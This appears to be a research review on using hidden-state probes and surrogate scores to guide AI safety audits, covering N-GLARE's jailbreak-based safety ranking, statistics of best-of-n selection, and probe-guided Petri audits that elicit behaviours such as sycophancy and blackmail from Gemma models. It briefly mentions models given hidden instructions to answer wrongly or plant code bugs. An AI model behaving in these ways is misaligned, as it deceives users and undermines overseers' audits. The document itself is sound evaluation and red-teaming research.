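| Direction of that change, relative to v | 0.201 | 0.257 |

Attention patterns were almost identical across models, and they were almost useless for predicting which sentences affected the answer. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had attention patterns like those of the larger models, although its answers had little in common with theirs. Measurements that need full access to a model explained attributions less well than deleting sentences did, even though deletion needs only output probabilities. The researchers call this an access–validity inversion.

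The geometry explains part of this. If deleting a sentence changes the hidden state by Δz, the attribution is

Δℓ = |Δz| · |v| · cos θ,

where the bars mean the length of a vector and θ is the angle between Δz and v. Models tend to agree on how far a deletion moves the hidden state, but not on whether it moves towards "true", towards "false" or sideways. A large sideways movement leaves the log-odds unchanged.

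For sentences in the passage alone, leaving out the instructions and the question, the size of the movement explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, but it couldn't predict whether a deletion would raise or lower the log-odds.

An open model can also predict another model's behaviour better on some prompts than on others. The best open stand-in for GPT-4o was Qwen 2.5-14B. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Choosing the prompts where the open model was most confident didn't improve the results for any of the twelve model pairs. A stand-in's average accuracy may therefore not reliably predict its accuracy on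 the unusual prompts that a search produces.

A length probe may still transfer despite these results. A probe learns whichever features predict the behaviour, whereas nobody had fitted the attention weights to predict attributions. Length could also depend on something general, such as difficulty, which models may share even when they rely on different sentences. But showing that one model's scores will predict another's behaviour requires measuring the target directly, because similar hidden states are not enough evidence.

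### Ranking models instead of prompts

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used hidden states to compare the safety of whole models. In red-teaming, the usual method, one model writes attacks, the target replies and a judge assesses the replies. N-GLARE instead runs each model over stored conversations and reads its hidden states just before each reply, without generating any text.

The conversations include harmless exchanges, attempts to talk a model into harmful behaviour (jailbreaks), and copies of those attempts in which the assistant refuses. For each model, the researchers find the main directions in which hidden states vary during harmless exchanges. They then follow the hidden states through the other conversations, measure the angle at which the states turn away from that normal range, and compare the distributions of angles between types of conversation. Their safety score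 rises when jailbreaks look very different from harmless exchanges, and when jailbreaks stay distinguishable from refusals until the end.

Lin and colleagues report that, across more than 40 models, this ranking agreed strongly with one from 21 red-teaming tests, though the agreement weakened slightly as they added models. They say their method takes less than 1% of the tokens and time that red-teaming does. The token figure is too low, because they count a whole forward pass as one token however long the conversation is.

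The ranking also depends on the choice of conversations. When the researchers switched from one set of jailbreaks to another, the two rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.54, which means about 77% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. That is enough to tell a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but not to rank models that are similarly safe.

N-GLARE shows that one procedure can give comparable results on many models. It recalculates everything from each model's own hidden states, so it doesn't carry scores from one model to another and can't rank a closed model. A good ranking of models also doesn't imply a good ranking of prompts for any one of them, because the score averages over many conversations and so removes the differences between prompts that a search needs.

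### Asking the target directly

A searcher who can't read a closed model's hidden states can use that model's responses instead of another model's hidden states. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked the target model follow-up questions and trained a linear predictor on the probabilities of its responses. The predictor predicted whether the model had answered a question correctly, and in some cases it did better than linear predictors with access to the model's internals.

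The same method detected when a model had hidden instructions to answer wrongly or put bugs in code. It could also tell different models apart, which would help a customer check that a provider is supplying the model it advertises. But if models respond to the same questions in recognisably different ways, a predictor trained on one may well need refitting before it works on another.

This approach avoids transferring scores between models, because all of the information comes from the target. The searcher still has to measure the target directly to train the predictor, and then query it several more times for every new candidate. Some providers also withhold the probabilities, which is why Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families. A searcher could estimate the probabilities by asking each question many times and counting the responses, but this would take even more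 queries.

Sam and colleagues didn't test the method on answer length. To predict length, the questions would have to come before the target answers the prompt, since asking them after the answer is finished saves no time. For example, one could ask a model whether a puzzle looks likely to need a lot of work and have it reply with a single token. This would take constant time in the same sense as a probe does, but it is an open question whether the replies would predict length as well as hidden states do.

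## How much does a given correlation buy?

A search uses its surrogate reward to choose between candidates, so a correlation is useful to the extent that it improves those choices. If scores and behaviour are both bell-shaped, a formula gives the expected improvement. The calculations below use 0.556, the correlation that Liu and colleagues report between their probe's scores and Qwen3-32B's reasoning lengths.

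### The best of n

Let Y be a candidate's true value, such as the logarithm of its reasoning length, and let S be its surrogate score. Rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, then

Y = rS + √(1 − r²) · E,

where E is everything about Y that the score misses. E also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is independent of S.

The search scores n candidates and keeps the one with the highest S. Because E is independent of S, its average for the winner is still 0. The winner's expected true value is therefore

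gain = r · m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values. With direct measurement, r is 1 and the gain is m(n). *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits this result to the statisticians David and Galambos. Breeders use the same relation to predict how much a crop will improve in one generation. In *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection*, the response to selection is the intensity of selection times its accuracy (a correlation) times the standard deviation of the trait.

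No simple exact formula exists for m(n), but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a close one for any n from 2 to 100 million:

m(n) ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

For a group of eight, m(8) is 1.42, so choosing by direct measurement gains 1.42 standard deviations on average. Choosing by the surrogate gains 0.556 × 1.42 = 0.79, slightly less than the 0.85 gained by measuring three candidates directly and keeping the best.

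If the standard deviation of log length is 0.5, the candidate chosen using the surrogate would typically be about 1.5 times as long as the median candidate, and the one chosen by direct measurement would be about twice as long as the median.

The surrogate's choice is also much less reliable. By David and Galambos's result, the variance of the chosen candidate's true value is (1 − r²) + r² · Var(max S), which is about 0.81 here. That value has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.90, so the chosen candidate is worse than average nearly one time in five. With exact direct measurement, that happens only if all eight candidates are worse than average, a 1 in 256 chance.

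The formula requires the correlation among the candidates the search compares, but 0.556 is the correlation across pooled puzzles. With the illustrative within-group correlation of 0.32 from earlier, the surrogate's gain falls to 0.46, less than the 0.56 from measuring just two candidates. The standard deviation may also be smaller within a group than across the pooled puzzles.

### The break-even point

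Scoring more candidates can make up for a surrogate's low correlation. Measuring ten candidates directly gains m(10) = 1.54. Matching this with r = 0.556 requires m(n) = 1.54/0.556 = 2.77, or about 210 candidates. If only scoring and measuring use compute, the surrogate saves compute when one score takes less than about a twentieth as much as one measurement.

The required number rises steeply as the correlation falls, because m(n) grows so slowly.

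| Correlation | Candidates to score to match ten measurements | Break-even cost of a score, as a share of one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | about 1/1.4 |
| 0.75 | 31 | about 1/3 |
| 0.556 | 210 | about 1/21 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | about 1/1,000 |
| 0.32 | 750,000 | about 1/75,000 |

Drug companies face a similar trade-off when they screen compounds with cheap laboratory tests. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models the test result and the drug's eventual clinical performance as jointly normal. Over much of the range studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of selected compounds that worked by more than screening ten times as many did. The best-of-n formula gives a similar trade-off between correlation and number of candidates. If the length probe's correlation were 0.456 instead of 0.556, matching ten measurements would take about 1,600 scores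 instead of 210.

The length probe easily meets the speed condition, even at the slowest earlier estimate of 35 milliseconds per score against 86 seconds per measurement. But the surrogate route also requires writing 210 candidates instead of ten. If writing each one takes two seconds, as in the earlier examples, the surrogate route takes about 427 seconds and direct measurement about 880. The surrogate route is then only about twice as fast, and running the ten measurements in parallel could eliminate that advantage.

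These figures treat a direct measurement as exact. But if the searcher wants prompts that produce long responses on average, a single run gives only a noisy estimate of that average. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) models companies choosing between proposals and shows that the noisier the estimates, the lower the true value of the proposals that rank highest.

Random variation between runs favours the surrogate. Suppose it accounts for a fifth of the variance in measured lengths. A single run then has a correlation of √0.8 = 0.89 with the prompt's average, which lowers the gain from ten measurements to 1.38. The surrogate's correlation with the average is 0.556/0.89 = 0.62, higher than its correlation with single runs, so it now needs only about 45 candidates to match ten measurements.

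### Measuring only the best few

A searcher can also combine the two methods by scoring many candidates, measuring only the highest-scoring ones, and keeping the best of those. Suppose the surrogate scores 100 candidates and the searcher measures the top ten. Their average score is 1.73, so their average true value is 0.556 × 1.73 = 0.96. Their true values still have a standard deviation of about 0.86, because the score leaves most of the variation unexplained. Picking the one with the highest measured value adds 1.54 × 0.86 = 1.32, for a total gain of about 2.3.

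Measuring all 100 would gain 2.51, so a tenth of the measurements achieves about nine-tenths of the gain. The surrogate alone would have to score well over 20,000 candidates to reach a gain of 2.3.

Two-stage screening also does well when the aim is only to match ten direct measurements, because scoring 20 candidates and measuring the top three is enough. The table uses the same assumed times as before, with every measurement made separately.

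| Method | Candidates written | Candidates measured | Approximate gain | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure every candidate | 10 | 10 | 1.54 | 880 |
| Use the surrogate alone | 210 | 0 | 1.54 | 427 |
| Score, then measure the top three | 20 | 3 | 1.54 | 299 |

If writing candidates takes no compute, the two-stage version beats measuring all ten whenever 20 scores take less compute than seven measurements. A score could then use up to a third of the compute of a measurement, compared with a twentieth for the surrogate alone. This matters for a probe that replaces only the judge in an audit, since the target model still has to write a reply before the probe can score it.

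Similarly, the dairy breeding programmes in *Genomic Selection for Any Dairy Breeding Program via Optimized Investment* first choose which young males to test, then choose the elite sires from the results. Screening helps by making larger pools feasible, since it can't beat measuring every candidate in a fixed pool. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* makes this point about simulations of how well molecules fit a protein. The researchers could simulate every molecule in a library of 1.7 billion, but had to prioritise which ones to simulate in a library of 13.2 billion.

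A second surrogate is a poor replacement for the measurement stage. In one of Scannell and Bosley's comparisons, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each success. Two tests in a row with correlations of 0.7 needed 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. A second test could reduce the share of successes among the selected candidates if it correlated strongly with the first test but only weakly with the real outcome. Two probes trained on the same labels might well have this problem.

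### Estimating an average

The same correlation is much less useful for estimating a model's average behaviour over a large set of prompts than for finding its worst case.

Suppose that a probe scores 1,000 prompts and predicts an average answer length of 6,000 tokens. The auditor measures the answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts and gets an average of 7,000, but the probe's predictions for those 100 average 6,300. The sample therefore seems to contain a slightly higher share of long-answer prompts than the full set. Subtracting the 300-token difference from the measured average gives a corrected estimate of 6,700.

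Statisticians call the score a control variate when they use it in this way. In general,

corrected average = average measurement − λ · (average score of the measured prompts − average score of all prompts),

where λ sets the size of the correction. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) shows that the best choice of λ reduces the variance of the estimate to (1 − r²) times its original value. With r = 0.556, r² is 0.31, so the variance falls by 31%. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of measurements, 100 measurements do the work of 100/0.69 ≈ 145.

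That figure assumes that the searcher knows the average score exactly. If the 1,000 scored prompts are a sample from a larger population, 100 measurements combined with the scores give an estimate about as precise as 139 measurements alone. Scoring more prompts can raise this to at most 145. In a search, by contrast, scoring more prompts keeps increasing the gain as long as the formula holds.

*The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) gives variance reductions of 25% at a correlation of 0.5, 49% at 0.7 and 81% at 0.9. It adds that correlation matters more here than accuracy. A probe that overestimates every length by 2,000 tokens does no harm, because the error appears in both average scores and cancels.

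Researchers have developed this idea several times. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces it from survey sampling in the 1970s, through research on missing data, to prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method for combining many machine predictions with a few human labels. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) connects that method to control variates and to medical research on surrogate outcomes.

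Using a probe to correct an average has a smaller benefit than using it in a search, but it is also less risky. If λ is fixed beforehand and the prompts to measure are chosen at random, the corrected average is unbiased however bad the probe is. A useless probe only wastes the effort of scoring, or adds noise if λ is badly chosen. A search that keeps the prompts the probe ranks highest has no such correction, so the probe's errors directly affect the result.

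### Where the formula breaks

The gain of r · m(n) depends on the relation between score and behaviour staying the same at the highest scores. An overall correlation is weak evidence that it does, because very few of the points used to compute the correlation have scores that high.

Suppose the true value rises with the score as before, but stops rising once the score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Only about 7% of candidates score that high, so the overall correlation drops only from 0.556 to 0.53. But the gain can no longer exceed 0.556 × 1.5 = 0.83, so scoring 210 candidates, which previously matched ten measurements, now gains less than three would. The length probe could plausibly have this fault, since its training labels stopped at 16,384 tokens and the validation left out every puzzle that reached the limit.

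Rare but very large errors can do more damage. Suppose instead that the score is normal for 99% of candidates, but the other 1% have an irrelevant feature that adds five standard deviations to it. Pearson's correlation falls to 0.50, and the rank correlation hardly changes. A group of eight contains one of these candidates only about 8% of the time, so the expected gain is still 0.73. A group of 210 contains at least one 88% of the time, and one of them nearly always gets the highest score, so the expected gain is lower than with eight candidates, at just under 0.5.

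Measuring the top ten would expose most of these false winners, which is another reason to prefer two-stage screening. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with non-normal distributions and got results that were often similar but sometimes clearly different. Nobody has published how the length probe's errors are distributed, so 210 is best treated as a rough guide.

### A correlate is not a substitute

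When a search chooses from a fixed pool, it doesn't change the candidates, so the correlation within the pool is relevant evidence. Reinforcement learning changes how the candidates are written, so the correlation may no longer hold. This is more like giving a treatment than choosing a patient. Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades, because they often want to judge a treatment by a quick measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, instead of waiting for outcomes such as death.

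Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test for whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. His main criterion for this is

λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S),

where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the risk. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome, which rules out irrelevant measurements.

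The criterion applies only to the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A surrogate fails the criterion if a treatment affects the outcome by some other route.

Even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee that the criterion holds. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed this with two straight lines, one for each group in a trial. As an invented example, suppose each unit of a blood marker carries a 1% risk of a heart attack in the control group but a 2% risk in the group taking a drug. The marker predicts risk perfectly within each group. But if the drug lowers the average marker from 10 units to 6, the average risk rises from 10% to 12% even though the marker has improved.

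The slopes can differ because a surrogate often mixes harmful cases with harmless ones. Baker and Kramer give the example of adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Trials had shown that aspirin reduces the number of adenomas, but if it mostly prevents the ones that would never have become cancerous, it may do little to prevent cancer. A length probe might similarly give high scores both to puzzles that need long reasoning and to puzzles that merely resemble them, and a search could increase the share of the second kind.

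The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths even though they improved the surrogate, the extra beats. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The risk of death from an irregular heartbeat was 3.6 times as high on the drugs (*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*).

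That review also warns against applying the result to patients unlike those in the trial. Evidence that a surrogate fails can be as specific to its setting as evidence that it works. For example, Baker and Kramer note that statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, while combined hormone therapy also lowers it but causes more heart attacks.

CAST is an extreme case, but milder forms of the problem are common. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that proposed surrogates usually predict which patients will do well, but less often predict which treatments will help. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* classes a surrogate's correlation with survival as high if it is 0.85 or more and low if it is 0.7 or less. By that standard 0.556 is low, but the best-of-n formula shows that it can still help choose which prompts to measure.

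*Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls Prentice's definition scientifically sound but too strict for most trials. The definition would be much easier to test for a length probe, because running a model on a prompt takes minutes, while a trial can take years. The treatment here is the search, so to meet the definition, prompts with the same score must produce the same distribution of reasoning lengths, whether they were written before or after the search. Scoring the untrained puzzles and finished prompts that Liu and colleagues have already measured on Qwen3-32B would allow a direct comparison wherever the two sets of scores overlap. If they don't overlap, the search has moved outside the range in which anyone has checked the probe.

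## Does ranking by a probe improve the search itself?

A correlation is only indirect evidence that a surrogate reward will guide a search well. A more direct test is to run the same search with and without the surrogate and compare what each finds. Jao and Lampinen did this in a safety audit, using probes to choose which conversations to continue. They also ran a version that chose at random, which separates the effect of the probes from that of exploring more conversations.

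The audits build on Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the user and a judge model scores the conversation. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and the auditor invents the details, writes the user's messages and simulates any tools the target tries to use. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else. Early versions of the auditor rarely did this and kept asking in similar ways, so the developers rewrote its instructions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version now in use, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, allows up to 30 turns per audit by default.

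### Conversations as a tree

Each rollback starts a new branch, so an audit forms a tree. A node is one message from the auditor and the target's reply, and its children are the nodes that directly follow it. A judge gives every node a score r between 0 and 1 for how strongly the target's replies so far show the behaviour or move towards it.

The search has to decide which nodes to continue from. The current score can mislead, because a target may resist for several turns before it gives in. Jao and Lampinen therefore define the value V of a node as its own score plus the later scores it leads to, multiplied by 0.9 for each turn of delay. At the end of a branch, V equals r. For an earlier node s, they use two versions:

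- expected value: V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (average V of its children)
- maximum value: V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (highest V among its children)

These formulas come from the Bellman equations, which define value in reinforcement learning. In theory they cover every message the auditor might write and every possible reply, but in practice they cover only the branches the audit tried. Applying them from the last turn to the first is called a backup.

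In an invented three-turn audit, the first message gets a harmless reply (A). The auditor then tries two follow-ups, B and C, and continues each for one more turn, B to D and C to E.

| Node | Turn | Judge score | Expected value | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| B (after A) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| C (after A) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| D (after B) | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
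| E (after C) | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

B's value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and C's is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48. A's expected value is 0 + 0.9 × (0.91 + 0.48)/2 = 0.63, and its maximum value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82. At turn 2, C has the higher judge's score, but B has nearly twice the value because it leads to D.

The value adds up the scores, whereas the study's final measure is the highest single score, so the two can rank conversations differently. A conversation that scores 0.5 at all three turns has a value of 1.36 at the start. One that scores 0, 0 and 1 has a value of only 0.81, although it contains the worse failure. This difference is probably smaller in real audits, because the judge scores all of the target's replies so far, and a serious failure should keep the later scores high too.

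### From hidden states to a value

To train the probes, Jao and Lampinen ran audits, had a judge score every node and calculated the values by backup. They then took the target's hidden states at one layer for every token in a node, covering both the message and the reply, and averaged them into a single vector h. This averaging is called mean-pooling. The probe is linear:

predicted value = w · h,

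where the weights w minimise the squared difference from the calculated values. Each behaviour and each model size has its own probe, which reads whichever layer did best on a validation set.

Because the probe is linear, its reading of the average hidden state equals the average of its readings of the individual tokens. If 30 of 300 tokens had a reading of 1 and the rest had 0, the node would score 0.1. A short bad passage in a long reply could therefore have little effect on the score. Max-pooling, which worked well for Chrabąszcz and colleagues, avoids this problem, but Jao and Lampinen tried only the mean.

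The value also includes the node's own score, so a probe can do well by recognising behaviour that is already visible in the reply. The researchers didn't test a probe trained on the current score alone, with a discount of 0 instead of 0.9, so we don't know whether looking ahead helps the search.

Some separate evidence suggests that hidden states reflect where a text is heading. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B's hidden states that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Steering the model towards high value made it correct itself less. But a value probe predicts an auditor's success against the model, not the model's success at its own task.

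### Four branches out of eight

Beam search continues several branches at once. At each turn, the auditor writes two possible messages for each of the four live nodes. The target replies to all eight, and the search ranks the new nodes and keeps the top four. It may keep both children of one node and neither child of another. Over 12 turns, the target writes 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 replies.

Keeping half the candidates is fairly weak selection. If the scores are normally distributed, the best four of eight average 0.73 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.42 for the single best. Even if the search picks its four survivors at random, at least one of a node's two children survives 79% of the time, so a promising conversation has a good chance of continuing for another turn even if the ranking is poor.

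The targets were models from Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The 18 target behaviours included sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout, and Jao and Lampinen compared five kinds of audit:

- a standard Petri audit, cut off once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search
- beam search that keeps four nodes at random
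- beam search ranked by a probe for expected value
- beam search ranked by a probe for maximum value
- beam search ranked by Claude Opus 4.8, which reads each branch and forecasts how strongly the target will show the behaviour in the coming turns

They ran each kind ten times for every behaviour and model size, which makes 2,700 audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored every node, and the highest score was the audit's result. The table gives the averages.

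| Kind of audit | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Petri audit | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, expected-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, maximum-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The 95% interval on each average is between ±0.07 and ±0.11, partly because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. The differences below are more precise because they compare two kinds of audit on the same behaviour, which removes that variation.

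### Random choice does most of the work

Beam search with random choice beat the standard Petri audit by 0.24 on the 4B model and by 0.15 on each of the larger ones, and all three intervals exclude zero. These gains were 60% to 80% of the probes' total lead over Petri, depending on the probe and the model. The abstract reports a gain of roughly 50% for the full method, but the probes raised scores by only about 10% to 15% over random choice.

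Jao and Lampinen attribute the gain from random choice to breadth and to the repeated scoring of sibling nodes. Repeated scoring can't explain it, because the random version doesn't use scores. Breadth is a plausible cause, but beam search also takes away the control over rollbacks that the auditor has in a Petri audit. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an auditor's success can be sensitive to the context it receives, so the different set-up could also have affected the messages.

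The success measure may also favour beam search, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of replies scored. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of 96 would average about 0.05 more than the highest of 48. Two methods that use the same number of tokens can still produce different numbers of replies, and the paper gives no count for the Petri audits. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are similarly flawed because the figures come from different procedures. This problem doesn't affect comparisons among the beam searches, which all have a budget of 96 replies.

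Comparisons with random search have made other search methods look less effective. In neural architecture search, where a program designs neural networks, Li (2019) found in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that random search with early stopping did at least as well as one of the leading methods. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), strongly recommends comparing against random search, though it notes that random search does badly in some large search spaces. In the audits, a comparison with Petri alone would have suggested that the probes added 0.22 to 0.34. Liu and colleagues' ten-model comparison has no random baseline, so the contribution of their surrogate is still unknown.

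### What the probes add

Both probes beat random choice on all three models, by 0.06 to 0.10 on average, and all six intervals exclude zero. (Subtracting the rounded averages in the table gives slightly different figures.) This is better evidence for a surrogate than a correlation over a fixed set of examples, because it comes from the choices a search has to make.

Jao and Lampinen also report a C-index above 0.8 for recognising nodes that the judge would flag. Like AUROC, this is the share of pairs that the probe ranks correctly. Pooling could inflate the figure if the pairs mix different scenarios, as it could for the length probe. A search compares only eight candidates from the same scenario, so whatever the probe picks up from the scenario's description shifts all eight scores by similar amounts and hardly affects their order. The paper lists five checks for this kind of leak, such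 as whether a probe can predict the judge's score before the target has replied, but doesn't give the results. Such a leak would inflate the C-index much more than the lead over random choice.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a correlation pooled across prompts can mislead. On 5,000 prompts with four responses each, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all prompts but only 0.27 within a prompt. Choosing responses by the judge's scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have made over random choice. We can't calculate this share for the audits because we don't know what perfect choice would have found. But no audit can score above 1, and the probes closed between 25% and 42% of the gap between random choice and that limit.

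Earlier experiments by Jao and Lampinen show another way that accuracy on held-out data can mislead. They trained probes to distinguish conversations that show a behaviour from matching ones that don't, and created the matching conversations in four ways. In one method, a separate model wrote the harmless reply, and in another, the target wrote it under a different system prompt. Probes trained on either kind reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data of the same kind, but averaged only 0.51 and 0.43, respectively, on the other kinds. The first probes had apparently learned to detect writing style, and the second had learned to detect length. Probes trained on the remaining two kinds scored just 0.64 and 0.66 on their own data but did almost as well on the other kinds. Training on a balanced mixture of all four worked best, with an average of 0.72.

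A learned score doesn't always improve a search. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution to guide several kinds of tree search. None did significantly better than generating eight full solutions and choosing the one with the best final score, a method that was right 72.7% of the time. Beam search reached at most 71.9%, and the tree searches generated far more tokens. Near the end of a solution, the scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5, but ten steps earlier the correlation was only 0.37. Jao and Lampinen don't report their probes' accuracy turn by turn, so the probes could have a similar weakness early in a conversation.

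Bad scores also do less harm in an audit. In a mathematics search, the scoring model chooses the one answer that is submitted. In the audits, a separate judge looks for the worst node, and a single failure is enough. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is the share of problems with at least one right answer among the eight solutions, which was 79.8%. The 7-point gap between the two figures comes from having to pick the right solution.

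### Replacing the judge

The probes did about as well as the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. On each model, the maximum-value probe's average was within 0.04 of the judge's, and the expected-value probe's was within 0.05. The expected-value probe did 0.05 worse than the judge on the 4B model and 0.05 better on the 27B model. But the judge's lead over random choice on the 27B model was only 0.04 ± 0.07, so matching it there is little evidence that a probe helps the search. The results on the two smaller models are stronger evidence, because the judge clearly helped the search on both.

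The judge might have done better if it had compared branches directly. Instead, Opus scored each branch separately from 0 to 100, and the search used the median of three scores. In Landesberg's data, separate scoring left 67% of pairs tied, and the judge achieved 21% of the possible improvement. When it compared two responses directly, it achieved 61%. A probe's scores are rarely tied because the search doesn't round them.

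Training the probe on the maximum value rather than the average made little difference. The maximum-value probe led by 0.04 on the 4B model, and the two were level on the larger models. With only two children per node, the average and the maximum are usually close, so the two probes are trained on very similar numbers. Jao and Lampinen suggest that a search with more candidates per node would distinguish them better.

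The main benefit of a probe is that it saves compute. Ranking by Opus takes 3 × 96 = 288 judge calls per audit. Ranking by a probe takes none, because it uses hidden states that the target already computes while writing. Every audit still needs 96 messages from the auditor, 96 replies from the target and up to 96 scores from the final judge. If each counts as one call, the total falls from 576 to 288. The compute saved could be more or less than half, depending on model sizes and text lengths.

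The probe doesn't reduce the compute needed for generation, because the target must still write every reply before the probe can score it. Nobody has tested this on audits, but a probe that read only the auditor's message could reject weak candidates before the target replied to them, which would let the search consider many more.

Collecting the training data also takes compute, and the paper doesn't report how many audits were used. If there were 50 audits of 96 nodes each, with one judge call per node, the data would have taken 4,800 calls for one behaviour. The probe would need to guide 17 audits to save that many. The searcher can skip most of this work if scored audits of an older model already exist.

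### Labels from a smaller model

Older audits are also useful because a well-behaved target provides few examples of bad behaviour to train on. Jao and Lampinen therefore tested whether labels transfer between models, using their audits of Gemma 3 4B to fit a new probe for each larger model. The table compares each probe with one trained on the larger model's own audits.

| How the search chose branches | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
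|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Expected value, own audits | 0.79 | 0.81 | not run |
| Expected value, 4B audits | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Maximum value, own audits | 0.80 | 0.80 | not run |
| Maximum value, 4B audits | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On the two Gemma 3 models, the source of the labels made almost no difference, and the intervals make a loss of more than about 0.03 unlikely. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, each probe beat random choice by 0.11 and did better on 15 of the 18 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the final scores for that model, so they aren't comparable with the other columns.

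This experiment transfers only labels, because every target received a new probe fitted to its own hidden states. The results show that conversations in which a small model misbehaves are useful examples for finding misbehaviour in a larger one. They don't test the paper's broader conclusion that a probe's direction isn't specific to the model that produced its training audits. The weights fitted to the 4B model's hidden states wouldn't work on the larger models, whose vectors have a different length.

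It's also unclear whether the search needs the target's hidden states. During training, the target only reads text that another model wrote, so the probe may have learned to recognise a certain kind of conversation. If so, the 4B model could read the larger model's replies, and a probe on its hidden states might rank them just as well. Auditors could then use the probe on closed models, which the current method can't handle because it needs white-box access. Jao and Lampinen didn't compare their probes with a trained predictor that uses only the text, or with one that uses another model's hidden states.

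The experiment also didn't include a target that almost never misbehaves, which is the kind that would benefit most. Such a target would be a harder test, because the conversations that make a weak model misbehave may have no effect on it. Random choice alone reached 0.72 on Gemma 3 27B, so that model's own audits must have contained plenty of bad behaviour. All the targets were Gemma models, so it is unclear whether the labels would be equally useful for another developer's model.

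### The highest of many scores

Each result in these tables is the highest of up to 96 judge scores, averaged over many audits. An audit with one reply that scores 0.9 gets the same result as an audit with fifty such replies. This is useful for checking whether a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the failure happens. A score of 0.8 isn't a probability, since the judge gives partial credit for moving towards the behaviour. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores are rarely useful, though comparisons between them generally are.

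The highest score also tends to be too high, because the winning node is often one that the judge happened to overrate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average excess for bell-shaped scores as

excess = (1 − h²) · σ · m(n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and m(n) is the expected maximum from the best-of-n formula. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, two scores from the same judge for the same transcript usually had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, which suggests an h² of about 0.8. If σ were 0.2, the excess for 96 nodes would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 2.49 = 0.10. The real excess is probably smaller, because scores from the same conversation tend to be similar and none can exceed 1.

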